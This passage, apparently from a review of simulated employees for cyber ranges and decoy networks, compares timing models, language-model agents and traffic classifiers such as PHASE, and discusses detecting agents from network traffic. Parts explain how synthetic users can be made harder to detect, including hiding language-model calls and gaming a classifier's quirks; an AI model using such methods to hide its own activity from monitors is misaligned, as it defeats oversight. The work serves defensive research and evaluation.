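| Number of correspondents | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Reciprocity | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Two-message patterns (2 hours) | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Three-message patterns (24 hours) | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The plain Hawkes process was closer to the Enron archive on seven of the 15 measures and the combined system on seven, with one tie. On the IETF archive, the plain process was closer on nine and the combined system on five, again with one tie. Adding a language model therefore often made the rhythm and overall shape of the network less realistic. This may be partly because the agents can change the suggested times or decline to write.

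The language model helped reproduce reply patterns, presumably because it processes the messages, whose content can indicate who should answer. It also better reproduced which people were the main go-betweens in the network. On the IETF data, the overlap between the real and simulated top ten go-betweens rose from 0.56 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. In runs of up to 32 days, the combined system remained stable, while the plain process gradually got worse at reproducing three-message patterns.

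Miao and colleagues describe the combined system as the most balanced, which is fair if reply patterns matter as much as rhythm. A plain Hawkes process produces no text, so it cannot be a synthetic user by itself. But a builder could give it more control than Miao and colleagues did, for example by requiring the synthetic user to act whenever the process wakes it and leaving only the replies to the language model.

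In Miao and colleagues' phishing test, simulated recipients were worst at recognising phishing that appeared to come from a manager two levels above them (an AUC of 0.463, compared with 0.621 when the apparent sender was a teammate). The recipients were language models too, so the test does not show how real employees would react.

### When there is no archive to copy

Both of Miao and colleagues' repairs require data from the organisation being simulated. The triggers require real messages from the simulated period, and the Hawkes process requires a history of when each person wrote. Even a real archive may contain little data on a quiet employee. The median Enron employee in the study sent 87 emails in about 28 months, or roughly three a month. The simulated weeks come from busier periods, but a month of history is still little data for estimating 168 separate base rates.

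A builder simulating a fictional company could borrow timing from a real one. This is less risky than borrowing text, because rates and decay times do not contain anyone's words. Miao and colleagues did not test whether rates from one organisation suit another, and the differences between Enron and the IETF suggest that the choice would matter.

The other option is to write rules. OrgForge gives every pair of people a number for the strength of their relationship. The number starts at 10.5 for two people in the same department, 5.5 for two department heads and 0.5 for most other pairs. Each day the program multiplies it by 0.97, with a minimum of 0.5, and adds 4 if the two handled an incident together, 3 for a code review, 2 for a one-to-one meeting and 1.5 for a chat.

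For example, if an engineer and a salesperson deal with an incident together, their relationship score rises from 0.5 to about 4.5, then falls to 1.8 after 30 days without contact. When someone has to escalate a problem, the program searches for a route through strong relationships, so one incident can affect who hears about the next. Such rules let past contact shape correspondence without any private data. However, Flynt set the numbers by hand, and the resulting network is realistic only if real working relationships strengthen and fade at similar rates.

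### Simulating whole days in an office

*Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) compared simulated days with recordings of a real office. Eleven cameras filmed four rooms for one working week, or 43 hours. Human annotators labelled each person as using a computer, talking, eating, taking a break, using a phone, or being out of the room. The study focuses on five regular occupants.

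Cheng and colleagues measure a simulation's fidelity at three time scales. The finest covers how long each activity lasts and what follows it. The next covers how people divide their time within two-hour windows. The coarsest covers whole days, including how many times a person changes activity and how much that person's days differ from one another. At each scale, a simulation can match each individual or only the group's average.

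The six approaches in the study use the same basic agent but give it different information:

1. The agent gets only a name and pronouns.
2. It gets a persona that the real person wrote.
3. It gets a persona with habits that a language model inferred from the recordings.
4. It gets a persona and two of the person's real days as examples.
5. It gets a persona, but ordinary code chooses each activity from statistics of the person's behaviour. These cover what usually follows the current activity, what the person does at that time of day, and how long each activity lasts.
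6. It gets the inferred persona, and the language model's suggestions compete with the statistical ones.

Cheng and colleagues ran every approach on Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table's first two columns give the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the real recordings (0 means the two distributions are identical). The last column gives the average divergence between different days for the same person.

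| Approach | Division of time | Next activity | Changes of activity per day, compared with the real 26.7 | Variation between days (real: 0.097) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.21 | 0.36 | 13.0 fewer | 0.058 |
| Self-written persona | 0.24 | 0.35 | 10.8 fewer | 0.043 |
| Inferred persona | 0.19 | 0.31 | 15.0 fewer | 0.064 |
| Persona and two real days | 0.22 | 0.33 | 13.4 fewer | 0.044 |
| Persona and statistics | 0.010 | 0.107 | 38.0 more | 0.018 |
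| Inferred persona, statistics and model | 0.010 | 0.091 | 32.3 more | 0.026 |

A persona made little difference, even when the person it described had written it, and including two complete days of real recorded activity in the prompt did little either. But when the program used statistics from the same recordings to choose activities, the error in how time was divided among them fell by about 95%. Miao and colleagues found the same pattern. A month of email in the prompt barely improved the daily rhythm, but a Hawkes process fitted to past sending times improved it greatly. Language models seem to have trouble getting the right frequencies from examples of someone's behaviour, which ordinary code can do by counting.

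The figure of 0.010 makes the statistical approaches look more accurate than they are, because their statistics came from the same days used to test them. In a smaller experiment, Cheng and colleagues left out one day at a time and simulated it from the others. The statistical approaches' error in the division of time rose to between 0.071 and 0.075, still far below the 0.28 to 0.30 of the other approaches and close to the 0.065 from averaging the person's remaining days. Their advantage in predicting the next activity mostly disappeared, with errors of 0.32 to 0.35 compared with 0.36 to 0.50 for the other approaches.

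The statistics also introduced two new faults. One was that simulated employees changed activity too often, about 65 times in an eight-hour day. That is once every seven minutes, compared with about every 18 minutes for a real employee. Cheng and colleagues' program drew durations from recordings, as D2U did, so using recorded durations does not by itself prevent fragmented days. They suggest that the program might do better if it chose the next activity based on more than the current one.

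The other fault is that each simulated person's days were too similar. Every approach had this problem, but it was worst in the statistical ones, probably because they drew each day from the same average profile. A real employee might spend Tuesday in meetings and Wednesday at a desk, while a simulated one has a few meetings every day. Chen and colleagues found a related lack of variety between people. Their real users differed from one another much more than each user varied over time, but in the simulations the two kinds of variation were almost the same size.

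Averages can hide such errors. On all 13 measures that Cheng and colleagues checked, the simulation looked closer to the recordings when they averaged the five people first. An operator who checks only total activity could therefore approve an office whose individual employees would not convince an intruder on one of their desktops.

These results come from five people in one office, and the cameras recorded "using a computer" as a single activity, so the results can't be used to decide which programs a synthetic user should open or when it should log in. A builder could apply the same method to computer logs and try to restore the missing variety by keeping separate statistics for different kinds of day, much as D2U did for different kinds of hour. That would take a longer recording, because a single week contains at most five days per person.

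## Measuring realism from network traffic

Network traffic is much easier to collect than the camera recordings that Cheng and colleagues used. A switch can copy every packet to a separate monitoring machine, so there is no software on the simulated desktops or extra traffic for an intruder to notice. The monitor can also record real employees' traffic for comparison. Encryption hides the contents of most traffic, but the times and sizes of the packets remain visible.

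Network traffic gives researchers much the same information as many detectors, which work from copied traffic, and as an intruder who controls a router can collect. It misses activity that stays on the user's computer. An accountant who spends an hour on a spreadsheet stored on her own disk produces almost no traffic, so from traffic alone she can be hard to tell apart from a synthetic user that has crashed.

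Builders have rarely used this test. Lamp and colleagues at the University of Virginia cite a review in which only about 8% of cyber ranges prioritized realistic traffic. They found no quantitative method for judging synthetic users, so in 2025 they published one, PHASE (Passive Human Activity Simulation Evaluation).

### From connection logs to a score

PHASE uses logs from Zeek, a network monitoring program. Zeek writes one line for each connection, listing its start time, protocol, ports, duration, bytes and packets sent in each direction, and how it ended. The logs don't include anything the user typed or read.

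Lamp and colleagues sort these lines by device and day, then divide each day into 1,440 one-minute steps. Suppose Anna opens a news site at 9:53 and her browser makes 30 connections in that minute. PHASE merges them into one record with their average size and duration, their most common protocol and port, and the number of connections. Minutes without traffic get the value −1. This preserves how activity varies over the day but loses patterns shorter than a minute, such as the pauses between clicks.

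A neural network takes the whole day's traffic as input, but not the device's address. Its first layer detects short patterns across neighbouring minutes. Two LSTM layers then carry information along the sequence in both directions, so they can relate a busy morning to a quiet afternoon. After each LSTM layer, an attention step gives some minutes more weight than others. The network outputs the estimated probability that the traffic came from a device that a person uses.

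To train it, Lamp and colleagues needed traffic from devices of known type. They found none of seven existing datasets suitable, so they recorded traffic on a campus network during three academic terms. A panel of five people who knew the network, including faculty members and administrators, labelled each device from address records. The panel classed desktops and laptops as human, and printers, thermostats, single-board computers, server clusters and virtual machines as non-human. It left out phones because their addresses change.

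Each device has one label that applies to every day of its traffic. If a laptop installs updates on a Sunday while its owner is away, that Sunday still counts as human activity.

Lamp and colleagues trained a separate model for each term. They divided the data into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing.

| | Summer 2024 | Autumn 2024 | Spring 2025 |
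|---|---|---|---|
| Days recorded | 51 | 125 | 115 |
| Human devices | 50 | 103 | 117 |
| Non-human devices | 229 | 250 | 258 |
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 93.9% | 95.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.0% | 93.8% | 96.0% |
| Precision | 79.2% | 90.5% | 85.4% |
| Recall | 98.9% | 93.5% | 97.0% |

The summer model's precision and recall imply that only about one test day in nine came from a human device. A program that always answered "non-human" would therefore have been right about 89% of the time, which makes the model's 97.0% accuracy less impressive. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on human days and on non-human days, corrects for this imbalance and is still 98.0%. The models can clearly separate the two groups of devices, but about a fifth of the days that the summer model labelled human came from devices such as printers and servers. Lamp and colleagues suspect that offices were emptier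 in summer, which made human activity sparser and more ambiguous.

### Could the models have recognised individual devices?

Each laptop has its own traffic patterns, such as when it checks for updates and which services it contacts. If some of its days are in the training data and others are in the test data, a model can do well by recognising the laptop, without learning anything general about human activity. If the days are split randomly into ten parts and each part is used once for testing, a laptop that was active on 100 days would have about 90 of them in the training data each time.

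Lamp and colleagues say they kept the proportion of human and non-human days the same in every part of the data, but they don't mention keeping each device's days together. They used addresses "only for labeling and splitting the data". This could mean that they put all of a device's days in the same part, which would prevent the problem, or only that they used addresses to separate the logs into one sequence per device.

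The spread of the results doesn't settle whether each part held different devices or a random selection of days. The autumn accuracy varies by 7 percentage points between parts. With up to about 4,400 random days in each part, it should vary by less than one point. The large spread could mean that the parts held different devices, but it could also come from a training run that went badly. The summer accuracy varies by only 1 point, which fits random days better. It is safest to treat the figures of 93.9% to 97.0% as an upper limit on how well PHASE would do with new devices.

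### Turning a probability into a realism score

Lamp and colleagues score a synthetic user by running its traffic through a trained model and taking the output as a measure of behavioural fidelity. A day's traffic is rated "confidently human-like" at 0.8 or above, likely human from 0.6, ambiguous from 0.4, likely non-human from 0.2, and confidently non-human below 0.2. The boundary between the human and non-human classes is 0.5.

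Lamp and colleagues derive these bands from the lowest of the three accuracies, 93.9%. That figure measures how often a model chooses the right label, which does not establish what a score of 0.7 means. A 0.7 would be a poor result if real laptops averaged 0.95 on days outside the training data, but a good one if many of those days scored 0.7. They do not report how real laptops score on such days.

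A more basic difficulty comes from what such a probability compares. During training, Lamp and colleagues discarded enough non-human days to make the two classes equally common. A perfectly trained model would then give a day the score

*S* = *h* ÷ (*h* + *m*),

where *h* is how common such a day is among the human devices and *m* is how common it is among the non-human ones. A score of 0.31 would mean that the day is a little over twice as typical of the non-human devices as of the human ones.

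But *S* depends only on the ratio of *h* to *m*, so a day can be extremely rare among real users and still get a high score. Suppose the synthetic user's day looks like one laptop day in a million and one printer or server day in a hundred million. The score is then 0.99. A low score is more informative, because it means the traffic looks more like that of a machine nobody sits at. This interpretation holds only if the machine running the synthetic user otherwise resembles an ordinary desktop.

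### The scripted user from MITRE

Lamp and colleagues tried PHASE on the Human plugin, MITRE's scripted user for its attack simulation platform, Caldera. The plugin is meant to give the simulated attacker some ordinary user activity to hide behind. Several large research projects have used it.

The researchers installed the plugin on 14 virtual machines running Ubuntu Server, a version of Linux. They removed tasks that need Windows, such as opening Paint, and updated the software that controls the browser. Otherwise they kept the default settings. Each synthetic user opened a terminal, ran simple commands, browsed the web and visited YouTube, with random pauses between tasks.

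The average score ranged from 0.24 with the summer model to 0.31 with the autumn model. Scores varied considerably (the standard deviations were 0.18 and 0.22), so some days came closer to the border than others.

Lamp and colleagues used SHAP, a method based on game theory, to find out which features influenced the predictions. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs. Each input's share is its average effect on the prediction when it is added to different combinations of the other inputs.

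At 3:31 in the afternoon, for example, many connections and many incoming packets raised the score, but the plugin's users had few of either. Lamp and colleagues then made one change to the configuration, so that the user did nothing for an hour after a random number of tasks, as if at lunch or in a meeting. The scores rose with all three models, though the researchers show the new values only in a bar chart. The summer model again gave the lowest scores.

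The result shows that a small change to a scripted user's schedule can have a measurable effect, but it is less clear why the change worked. According to the SHAP analysis, the default users sent and received too little data, and an hour of idleness reduces the amount further. Lamp and colleagues find that, with the new configuration, low values of some features counted toward "human" at 9:53 a.m., and conclude that the timing and direction of traffic matter as well as its volume. They did not test breaks of other lengths or an unrelated change to the schedule, so it is hard to tell whether the users now resemble people who take breaks or whether the model responds well to long gaps for some other reason.

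### Laptops against printers

None of the non-human devices in PHASE's training data was designed to imitate a person. A model can learn to tell a laptop from a thermostat without learning the finer differences between a real employee and a good imitation. PHASE may therefore give high scores to synthetic users that a more specialised detector would easily identify.

Moser's classifiers for system logs, described earlier, are closer to the right design because they learned to separate a model-driven administrator from human participants working on the same problems. A version of PHASE could do the same with synthetic users as its non-human class. That class would have to include several kinds of synthetic user, or the model would learn only the behavior of one program.

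The choice of examples could also have made the Human plugin look worse than it is. The plugin ran on virtual machines with a server operating system, inside a server cluster, and the panel had labelled both virtual machines and server clusters as non-human. A person browsing from one of those 14 machines might have received a low score too. Leaving some of the machines idle and asking a few people to work on others would provide two useful controls. If the idle machines scored 0.05 and the people 0.9, an average of 0.3 for the plugin would be evidence about the plugin itself. If the people also scored 0.3, the plugin's score would mostly reflect the operating system. Lamp and colleagues report neither control. The improvement from the idle hour does show that behaviour matters to some extent, because the machines presumably stayed the same.

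Their SHAP results give a further reason to suspect that PHASE partly identifies kinds of machine. The features had high influence during working hours, but also from just after midnight until 1:25 a.m. and from 2:49 to 5:39 a.m., when few people are in the office. Lamp and colleagues attribute the overnight influence to automatic updates. Update traffic can show which operating system a laptop has, but not whether its owner behaves like an office worker.

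One of the three most influential features was the number of bytes the monitor failed to capture. This number depends on the monitor and the traffic's route, so a synthetic user cannot imitate it by behaving more like a person. Relying on it could also make a model trained on one network unreliable on another.

All the recordings come from one campus, so PHASE's model of a human day is based on an American university department. The staff were most active between about ten and five, and the autumn recording has a peak just before the deadline for dropping courses. Traffic from a factory or a hospital with night shifts would look quite different. Lamp and colleagues plan to test other time zones. For now, anyone simulating a bank in Frankfurt would do better to retrain the model on traffic from a bank, or at least from an ordinary company.

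### Tuning to one classifier

Lamp and colleagues used PHASE to find faults in the synthetic users, changed them, and used PHASE again to measure the improvement. This is a sensible way to develop a synthetic user, but the second measurement is weak evidence of realism, because a change can raise the score either by making the user more like a person or by fitting a peculiarity of the classifier.

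For instance, the model associates many incoming packets at 3:31 pm with human activity. A builder might raise the score by having every synthetic user download a large file at exactly that minute. This would look stranger than the original behaviour to an intruder or a detector monitoring the whole office. The idle hour has a milder form of the same problem. Real breaks vary in length, so a detector could flag the number of gaps that last exactly 60 minutes.

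The risk of exploiting the classifier by accident grows with the number of attempts. A researcher who makes one change by hand has little opportunity to do so. A program that tried thousands of configurations and kept the one with the highest score would probably find several of the classifier's peculiarities. A language model that rewrote the configuration after each score would have the same problem.

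The study itself provides some evidence against this explanation. Lamp and colleagues based their SHAP analysis on the spring model, but the scores also rose with the summer and autumn models. These models were trained on data from different months, so a peculiarity of the spring data is unlikely to have caused the rise. However, all three models share the same campus, labelling rules and network design, and many of the same devices, so comparing them would not reveal a fault they have in common.

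An independent check would use a detector that was not used to tune the synthetic users. Ideally, the detector would have a different design and be trained on another organisation's traffic, and the researchers would run it only once, after they had finished changing the users. The case study did none of this. It also included no users driven by language models, so PHASE does not yet show whether adding a language model makes traffic more human-like.

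### Training on agents and testing on people

Song, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs*, collected traffic from model-driven browsing to study website fingerprinting rather than to measure realism. In website fingerprinting, someone who can record encrypted traffic tries to guess which site a person is visiting. YouTube, for instance, produces long streams of large packets, whereas a Wikipedia page loads quickly and then produces no more traffic. A classifier can learn such differences from examples, but collecting examples from people is expensive.

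Researchers measure realism indirectly by training one classifier on synthetic browsing and another on human browsing, then testing both on traffic from real people. If the synthetic traffic lacks something important about how people use a site, the classifier trained on it should do badly.

For the human data, Song and colleagues paid 30 participants to browse 20 popular sites on laboratory desktops for over 100 hours in total. On each site, the participants did a few set tasks, such as searching for a product, and then explored freely. For the scripted data, a program visited the same 20 sites in a controlled browser. The model-driven data covers ten sites. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, received a persona and a screenshot and chose the next action, which a second agent carried out in a real browser.

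The program that ran the agents also adjusted their prompts. It rewarded a prompt when the resulting action succeeded, differed from recent actions or finished quickly. Every ten rounds, it replaced the worst fifth of the prompts with new ones written by Claude. The reward did not include resemblance to the human recordings, so this study avoids the main problem of tuning prompts to the realism test.

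Each sample contained only the sizes and times of 5,000 consecutive packets, and could begin in the middle of a visit. Song and colleagues tested nine published classifiers. The table shows the range of the classifiers' F1 scores for the 20 sites, before any model-driven traffic was involved.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted browsing | Scripted browsing | 0.82–0.99 |
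| Human browsing | Other samples of human browsing | 0.58–0.80 |
| Human browsing | A person left out of the training data | 0.25–0.51 |
| Scripted browsing | Human browsing | 0.02–0.10 |

In the last row, the classifiers' average recall was between 4% and 10%, close to the 5% expected from random guessing among 20 equally common sites. Near-perfect results on scripted traffic therefore did not predict how well a classifier would do on traffic from people. The third row shows how much people differ from one another, since even a classifier trained on 29 participants often failed on the thirtieth.

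The classifiers did much better when trained only on model-driven traffic. Three of the nine reached 51.8%, 60.3% and 74.4% accuracy on human browsing across the ten sites, where guessing would give 10%. Most classifiers trained on scripted traffic stayed below 17%, even with eight times as many samples. Accuracy rose steadily as Song and colleagues added model-driven samples, but barely improved with more scripted traffic.

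The higher figure in the abstract, an accuracy in "the 80% range", is for training on human and model-driven traffic together. One classifier, for example, improved from 50.3% to 84.9% when the researchers added the agents' traffic to the human data. This is good evidence that the agents' traffic is a useful supplement, but the results from model-driven traffic alone are a more relevant test of the agents' realism.

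### What success at fingerprinting shows

The scripted browser was a weak baseline. Song and colleagues describe it in two ways. In one passage, it plays videos, selects products and pauses at random. In another, it only loads a page, waits for a fixed time and moves on, without scrolling. If the second description is right, much of the agents' advantage may come from scrolling through feeds and watching videos. A better script could do that too, and the study doesn't show whether a language model would outperform such a script.

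The task's score also depends only on the aspects of traffic that distinguish one site from another. Working hours, breaks, the choice of sites and any connection between browsing and work have no effect on it. An agent that watched YouTube for exactly 20 minutes at 4 a.m. every day could still produce excellent examples of YouTube traffic. PHASE covers the whole day but averages away all detail within each minute, so its strengths are almost the opposite.

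One result shows that more useful training traffic isn't necessarily more realistic. A classifier called WFNet reached 74.4% on human traffic after training only on the agents' traffic, compared with 62.1% after training on people's. Song and colleagues suggest that the simulated users covered unusual paths through the sites that the participants missed. That may be so, but the score can't be a direct measure of realism, because the agents' traffic can't be more human than traffic from people. A training set can raise the score by being broader, larger or less noisy than real traffic.

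*Knowledge-to-Data* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Language models wrote records of wireless network traffic directly from descriptions of the protocol and its statistics, without any synthetic user generating the traffic. Detectors trained only on these records achieved F1 scores of up to 0.956. The records evidently contained what the detectors needed to recognise attacks, but nobody could use them in a live range as employee activity.

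The fingerprinting study does give reasonable evidence for the narrower claim that an agent's traffic on a site has many of the same site-specific patterns as a person's, and far more of them than a simple crawler's. Song and colleagues recorded people and agents on ten of the same sites, so they could also have trained a classifier to tell the two apart. That would have been the more direct test for a decoy network, but they do not report doing it.

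### Personas that show in the traffic

Song, Wang and Martin (2026), from the same Rutgers University group, extended this work to personas in *PersonaFingerprint*. They gave browsing agents 15 personas, including a "time-pressed tech professional", a cautious older user and a price-sensitive shopper. The agents visited ten sites, and a classifier had to identify the persona from 1,000 consecutive packets, again using only packet sizes and times. A sixteenth category covered personas outside the main set.

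The classifier was correct about 84% of the time when the researchers mixed traffic from all ten sites, compared with about 6% for guessing. Each session went entirely into either the training or the test data, so the classifier could not succeed by matching two pieces of the same session. Accuracy fell to 55% when it had 500 samples per persona instead of 5,000.

This does not necessarily contradict Cheng and colleagues' finding that a persona had little effect on how closely simulated office days matched real ones, because the two studies measure different things. A persona can change how an agent scrolls, searches and moves between pages without giving it a believable working day. The personas here also specified pace and browsing style, so differences in the traffic are less surprising.

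Distinct traffic is not necessarily realistic, since fifteen scripts with different fixed delays would also be easy to tell apart. Song, Wang and Martin recruited no human participants, so their study cannot show whether the agent playing an impatient reader browses like an impatient person, and they do not claim that it does. They also scored how closely the agents' actions matched their persona descriptions, and richer prompts raised this score from about 0.6 to about 0.85.

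The result means that simulated employees in a decoy network who share a persona may also share a recognisable traffic pattern, even when they visit different sites. The network's builder can reduce this risk by varying the browsing style within each job as well as between jobs.

### Agents and people on the same website

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared agents with people directly. They built a website with seven test pages and recorded visits by 30 people, six browsing agents and three conventional web crawlers. Each agent and crawler made 30 visits. The agents used recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. People and agents had the same task, which was to interact briefly with each page in turn.

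Kang and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the type of visitor from different kinds of evidence. They then repeated the test after removing features that might reveal the visitor's device, browser or network connection. The table shows how well the classifiers recognised the human visitors.

| Evidence | Can an observer on the network obtain it? | F1 for humans | F1 after removing those features |
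|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | Approximately | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Settings of the encrypted connection | Partly | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Headers sent with each request | No, if the traffic is encrypted | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Mouse, keyboard and scrolling | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Humans were the hardest of the ten types of visitor to recognise from timing alone. This is probably because they were 30 different people with different habits, so their pace varied enough to overlap with that of other visitors, whereas 30 visits by the same agent resemble one another. The crawlers were nearly always recognisable, and several agents had F1 scores of 0.90 or more, so an agent's pace can be distinctive during a short visit. A visit to seven pages is weak evidence about timing over a whole working day, but methods such as the Hawkes process can set that timing separately.

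The high scores for connection settings and headers call for more caution. To keep participants' addresses out of the logs, Kang and colleagues had all 30 people use the research team's laptop. A classifier could therefore have learned to recognise that laptop and its browser instead of human browsing in general. Removing the most revealing features lowered the score for connection settings, which suggests that this happened to some extent.

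The differences in headers still matter to anyone building synthetic users, because many of them come from the automation software. Four of the agents used a browser whose headers identified it as "headless", or running without a visible window. A synthetic user that operates the browser installed on its desktop, as GHOSTS does, should avoid this sign. An observer on the network normally cannot read the headers, but an intruder who takes over the company's internal web server can.

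Other studies from 2026 also found that agents are recognisable when the observer controls the website. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* reports that all six agents it tested differed from humans in their network, browser and header data. Wang (2026), in *FP-Agent*, found that typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished seven agents from people. These behaviours leave little or no direct trace in encrypted traffic, so an agent could pass a traffic test and still be recognised by someone watching the screen.

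### Traffic from the model itself

Unlike a scripted user, a model-driven user generates traffic by calling a language model. If these calls cross the monitored network, they can reveal the simulation even when the browsing looks natural. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites research in which classifiers identified the agent from recorded encrypted traffic with an F1 score of 0.866, and another study in which classifiers identified the underlying model with 97.7% balanced accuracy.

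Network traffic also shows the timing of an agent's actions. In *ANT* (2026), a dataset of agent traffic, bursts occur near the start of each action. In a simulated office, an observer might notice that an accountant's computer contacts the same server shortly before every new web page.

The builder can hide calls to the language model by sending them over a separate network, as Oak Ridge did with the control signals for its synthetic users, or by controlling the desktop from outside. The builder must also check that the monitor used for a realism test records only what an intruder could observe. Otherwise a classifier may learn to detect the model calls, and its score will not measure how realistic the simulated behaviour is.

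### Several measures instead of one score

A builder cannot tell from a single score which part of the behaviour is wrong. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026) uses separate measures to compare access requests from a simulated workforce with two public archives, the real logins in LANL and the synthetic logins and web requests in CERT.

One measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the daily rhythms, which was 0.17 for CERT's web requests. Another is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 when they are identical. The distance from CERT was 0.001 for the number of machines a person uses in a day. CERT's employees are themselves simulated, so these encouraging figures show only that two generators produce similar data.

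The third measure, the Gini coefficient, revealed a serious fault: activity was divided too evenly among the simulated employees. The coefficient is 0 if everyone is equally active and approaches 1 if one person does almost everything. It was 0.05 for the simulated workforce and ranged from 0.25 to 0.70 for the archives. If activity levels were spaced evenly between the least and the most active employee, a coefficient of 0.05 would mean that everyone was within 15% of the average, and 0.25 would mean that everyone was within 75%.

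PHASE could miss this uniformity because it scores each device's day separately. Twenty simulated employees could each have a plausible day and get a high score while all being almost equally busy. The real LANL archive is also an imperfect standard, because its user accounts include automated activity and most of them touch six or more machines a day. But a builder who knows that the workforce is too uniform can give some employees much more to do than others, then check whether the daily rhythm has stayed the same.

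## Whether synthetic users make intruders harder to detect

Synthetic users make an intruder harder to detect mostly by setting off false alarms, meaning alarms caused by harmless activity. A simulated workforce can match the daily rhythm and traffic of real employees without ever doing anything a detector would mistake for an attack. Such users make a network look busy but make an intruder only slightly harder to detect.

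### How false alarms hide an intruder

Suppose a range produces 100,000 harmless events and 10 malicious ones in a day, and a detector catches 9 of the 10. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless events, it raises 100 false alarms, so only 9 of its 109 alarms, or about 8%, are real. Now suppose the builder switches to more repetitive synthetic users and the false-alarm rate drops to 0.001%. The detector then raises only one false alarm, so 90% of its alarms are real. It looks far better with the repetitive users, although it is the same detector and catches the same nine malicious events.

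In general, the detector's precision (the share of its alarms that are real) is

*P* = *RM* ÷ (*RM* + *fN*),

where *M* is the number of malicious events, *R* the share of them that the detector catches, *N* the number of harmless events and *f* the false-alarm rate. *R* is 0.9 in both ranges, so a test that reports only the share of attacks caught would miss the difference.

An intruder can be caught even when precision is low, because one real alarm can be enough to reveal the attack. Suppose an analyst has time to investigate 20 alarms a day, picks them at random and always recognises a real one. In the quiet range, the analyst investigates all ten alarms. In the noisy range, the 20 alarms include at least one of the nine real ones about 85% of the time. If the false-alarm rate were 1%, there would be 1,000 false alarms and the chance would fall to about 17%.

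Some harmless events are much more likely than others to set off an alarm. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 look suspicious, such as an administrator logging in to a server at night, and the detector flags 5% of these and none of the rest. That would account for the 100 false alarms. Users who did only 20 suspicious-looking things a day would cause one false alarm. Another 100,000 ordinary page visits would cause none, so a builder who wants to hide an intruder gains little by adding browsing.

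A language model could help here by inventing reasons for dubious behaviour that no script writer thought of. An employee whose attachment is too large for the mail server might upload it to a file-sharing site, which looks much like data theft. But a model's faults also cause false alarms. Chimera's late-working employees, for example, would set off any alarm for activity after hours. Low detection scores, such as those on Chimera's logs, are not enough to show that the users are realistic, because a builder could also lower the scores by making users behave at random. The false alarms need to resemble those in a real office in kind and number.

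People who train in a range may also learn to filter out its synthetic users. SimSpace's *how user emulation brings cybersecurity training to life* says defenders soon recognise pre-recorded activity because it repeats. This is a sales argument rather than a measurement, since SimSpace sells user emulation. The concern is still reasonable, because a trainee who finds the intruder by ignoring all simulated activity can't use that skill at work.

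### Detectors that learn the simulator

Like that trainee, a detector may learn to tell the simulator from the attack tool instead of learning to tell harmless activity from malicious activity.

In a range where the GHOSTS client starts every employee's programs and MITRE's Caldera carries out every attack, a detector could get a perfect score by flagging anything that GHOSTS did not start. In a real company, which does not run GHOSTS, it would flag everything. A detector that flags only what Caldera started would also get a perfect score in the range, but in the company it would miss every intruder who uses other tools. A perfect score in the range therefore does not show that a detector would work in a real company.

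Changing one part of the test at a time can expose the problem. The table assumes a detector trained on simulator A and attack tool X.

| Test data | Result to look for | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator B, attack tool X | Many more false alarms | The detector learned simulator A's habits as the definition of harmless |
| Simulator A, attack tool Y | Many more missed attacks | The detector learned the marks of tool X |
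| Logs from a real company | Many more false alarms | The simulated users lack things that real employees do |

The last test is practical. Companies rarely know of enough attacks in their own logs to measure how many a detector catches, but they can estimate its false-alarm rate. If nearly all the activity in an ordinary week is harmless, nearly all the alarms are false, and staff can count them.

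Three of the detectors trained on CERT failed a version of the first test by flagging everything in Chimera's logs. The failure is hard to interpret by itself because the simulated companies and attacks changed along with the simulator. Researchers can narrow down the cause by running both simulators on the same office, with the same staff, programs and attacks. A pass is not conclusive either, because two simulators that control the browser through the same automation library may share a flaw that a detector relies on. The test on real logs therefore matters most.

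Researchers could also check whether a detector recognises malicious activity or only the tool that produced it. They could use the attack tool for some harmless maintenance, labelled as harmless, and the user simulator for some of the attack steps. A detector that recognises only the tool would then misclassify both.

### LMDG: scripted employees and labelled attacks

*LMDG* (Mabrouk, Hatem and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that shows how such shortcuts can arise even when its makers try to prevent them. The dataset covers lateral movement, which is an intruder's progress from one machine or account to the next. Lateral movement is hard to detect because the intruder often uses a real employee's login.

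The team built a small company with five departments on 25 virtual machines. No language model drives its employees. For each employee and day, a scheduling program first decides at random whether the person is absent, which is more likely at weekends. It then chooses, with unequal probabilities, whether the person starts on time, late, abnormally early or abnormally late, and draws an exact time from the matching interval. Similar draws set the end of the day, the lunch break and a few log-outs in between.

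These settings are guesses about how people behave, and some are doubtful. In one example, abnormally early starts fall between 3:30 and 7:29 in the morning and are most common near 3:30. But in most offices, someone who comes in early is much more likely to arrive at seven than at four.

At each scheduled login, a second program opens a remote session on the employee's machine and runs randomly selected actions from a script, including browsing, downloading files, starting local programs and visiting internal servers. It closes the session at the scheduled logout. Scripts can differ by department and by employee.

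Caldera carries out the attacks through small agent programs on the machines it has taken over. In one scenario, the intruder reaches a domain controller (a server that checks logins), extracts the password hash of an administrator who logged in recently, and uses the hash to open restricted files. The dataset contains 35 attacks from seven scenarios. Three of the scenarios succeeded and four failed.

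The most useful part of the work for anyone who runs synthetic users is the labelling. Mabrouk and colleagues' software traces every program that the Caldera agent's process started, directly or indirectly, during each attack step, and labels only those programs' log entries as malicious. A common method labels everything that happens during an attack as malicious, including an employee's harmless browsing on the same machine.

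Caldera's agents also exchange messages with their control server, and a detector could learn to recognise this traffic instead of the attack. Mabrouk and colleagues filter it out and criticise an earlier framework, LADEMU, for leaving it in.

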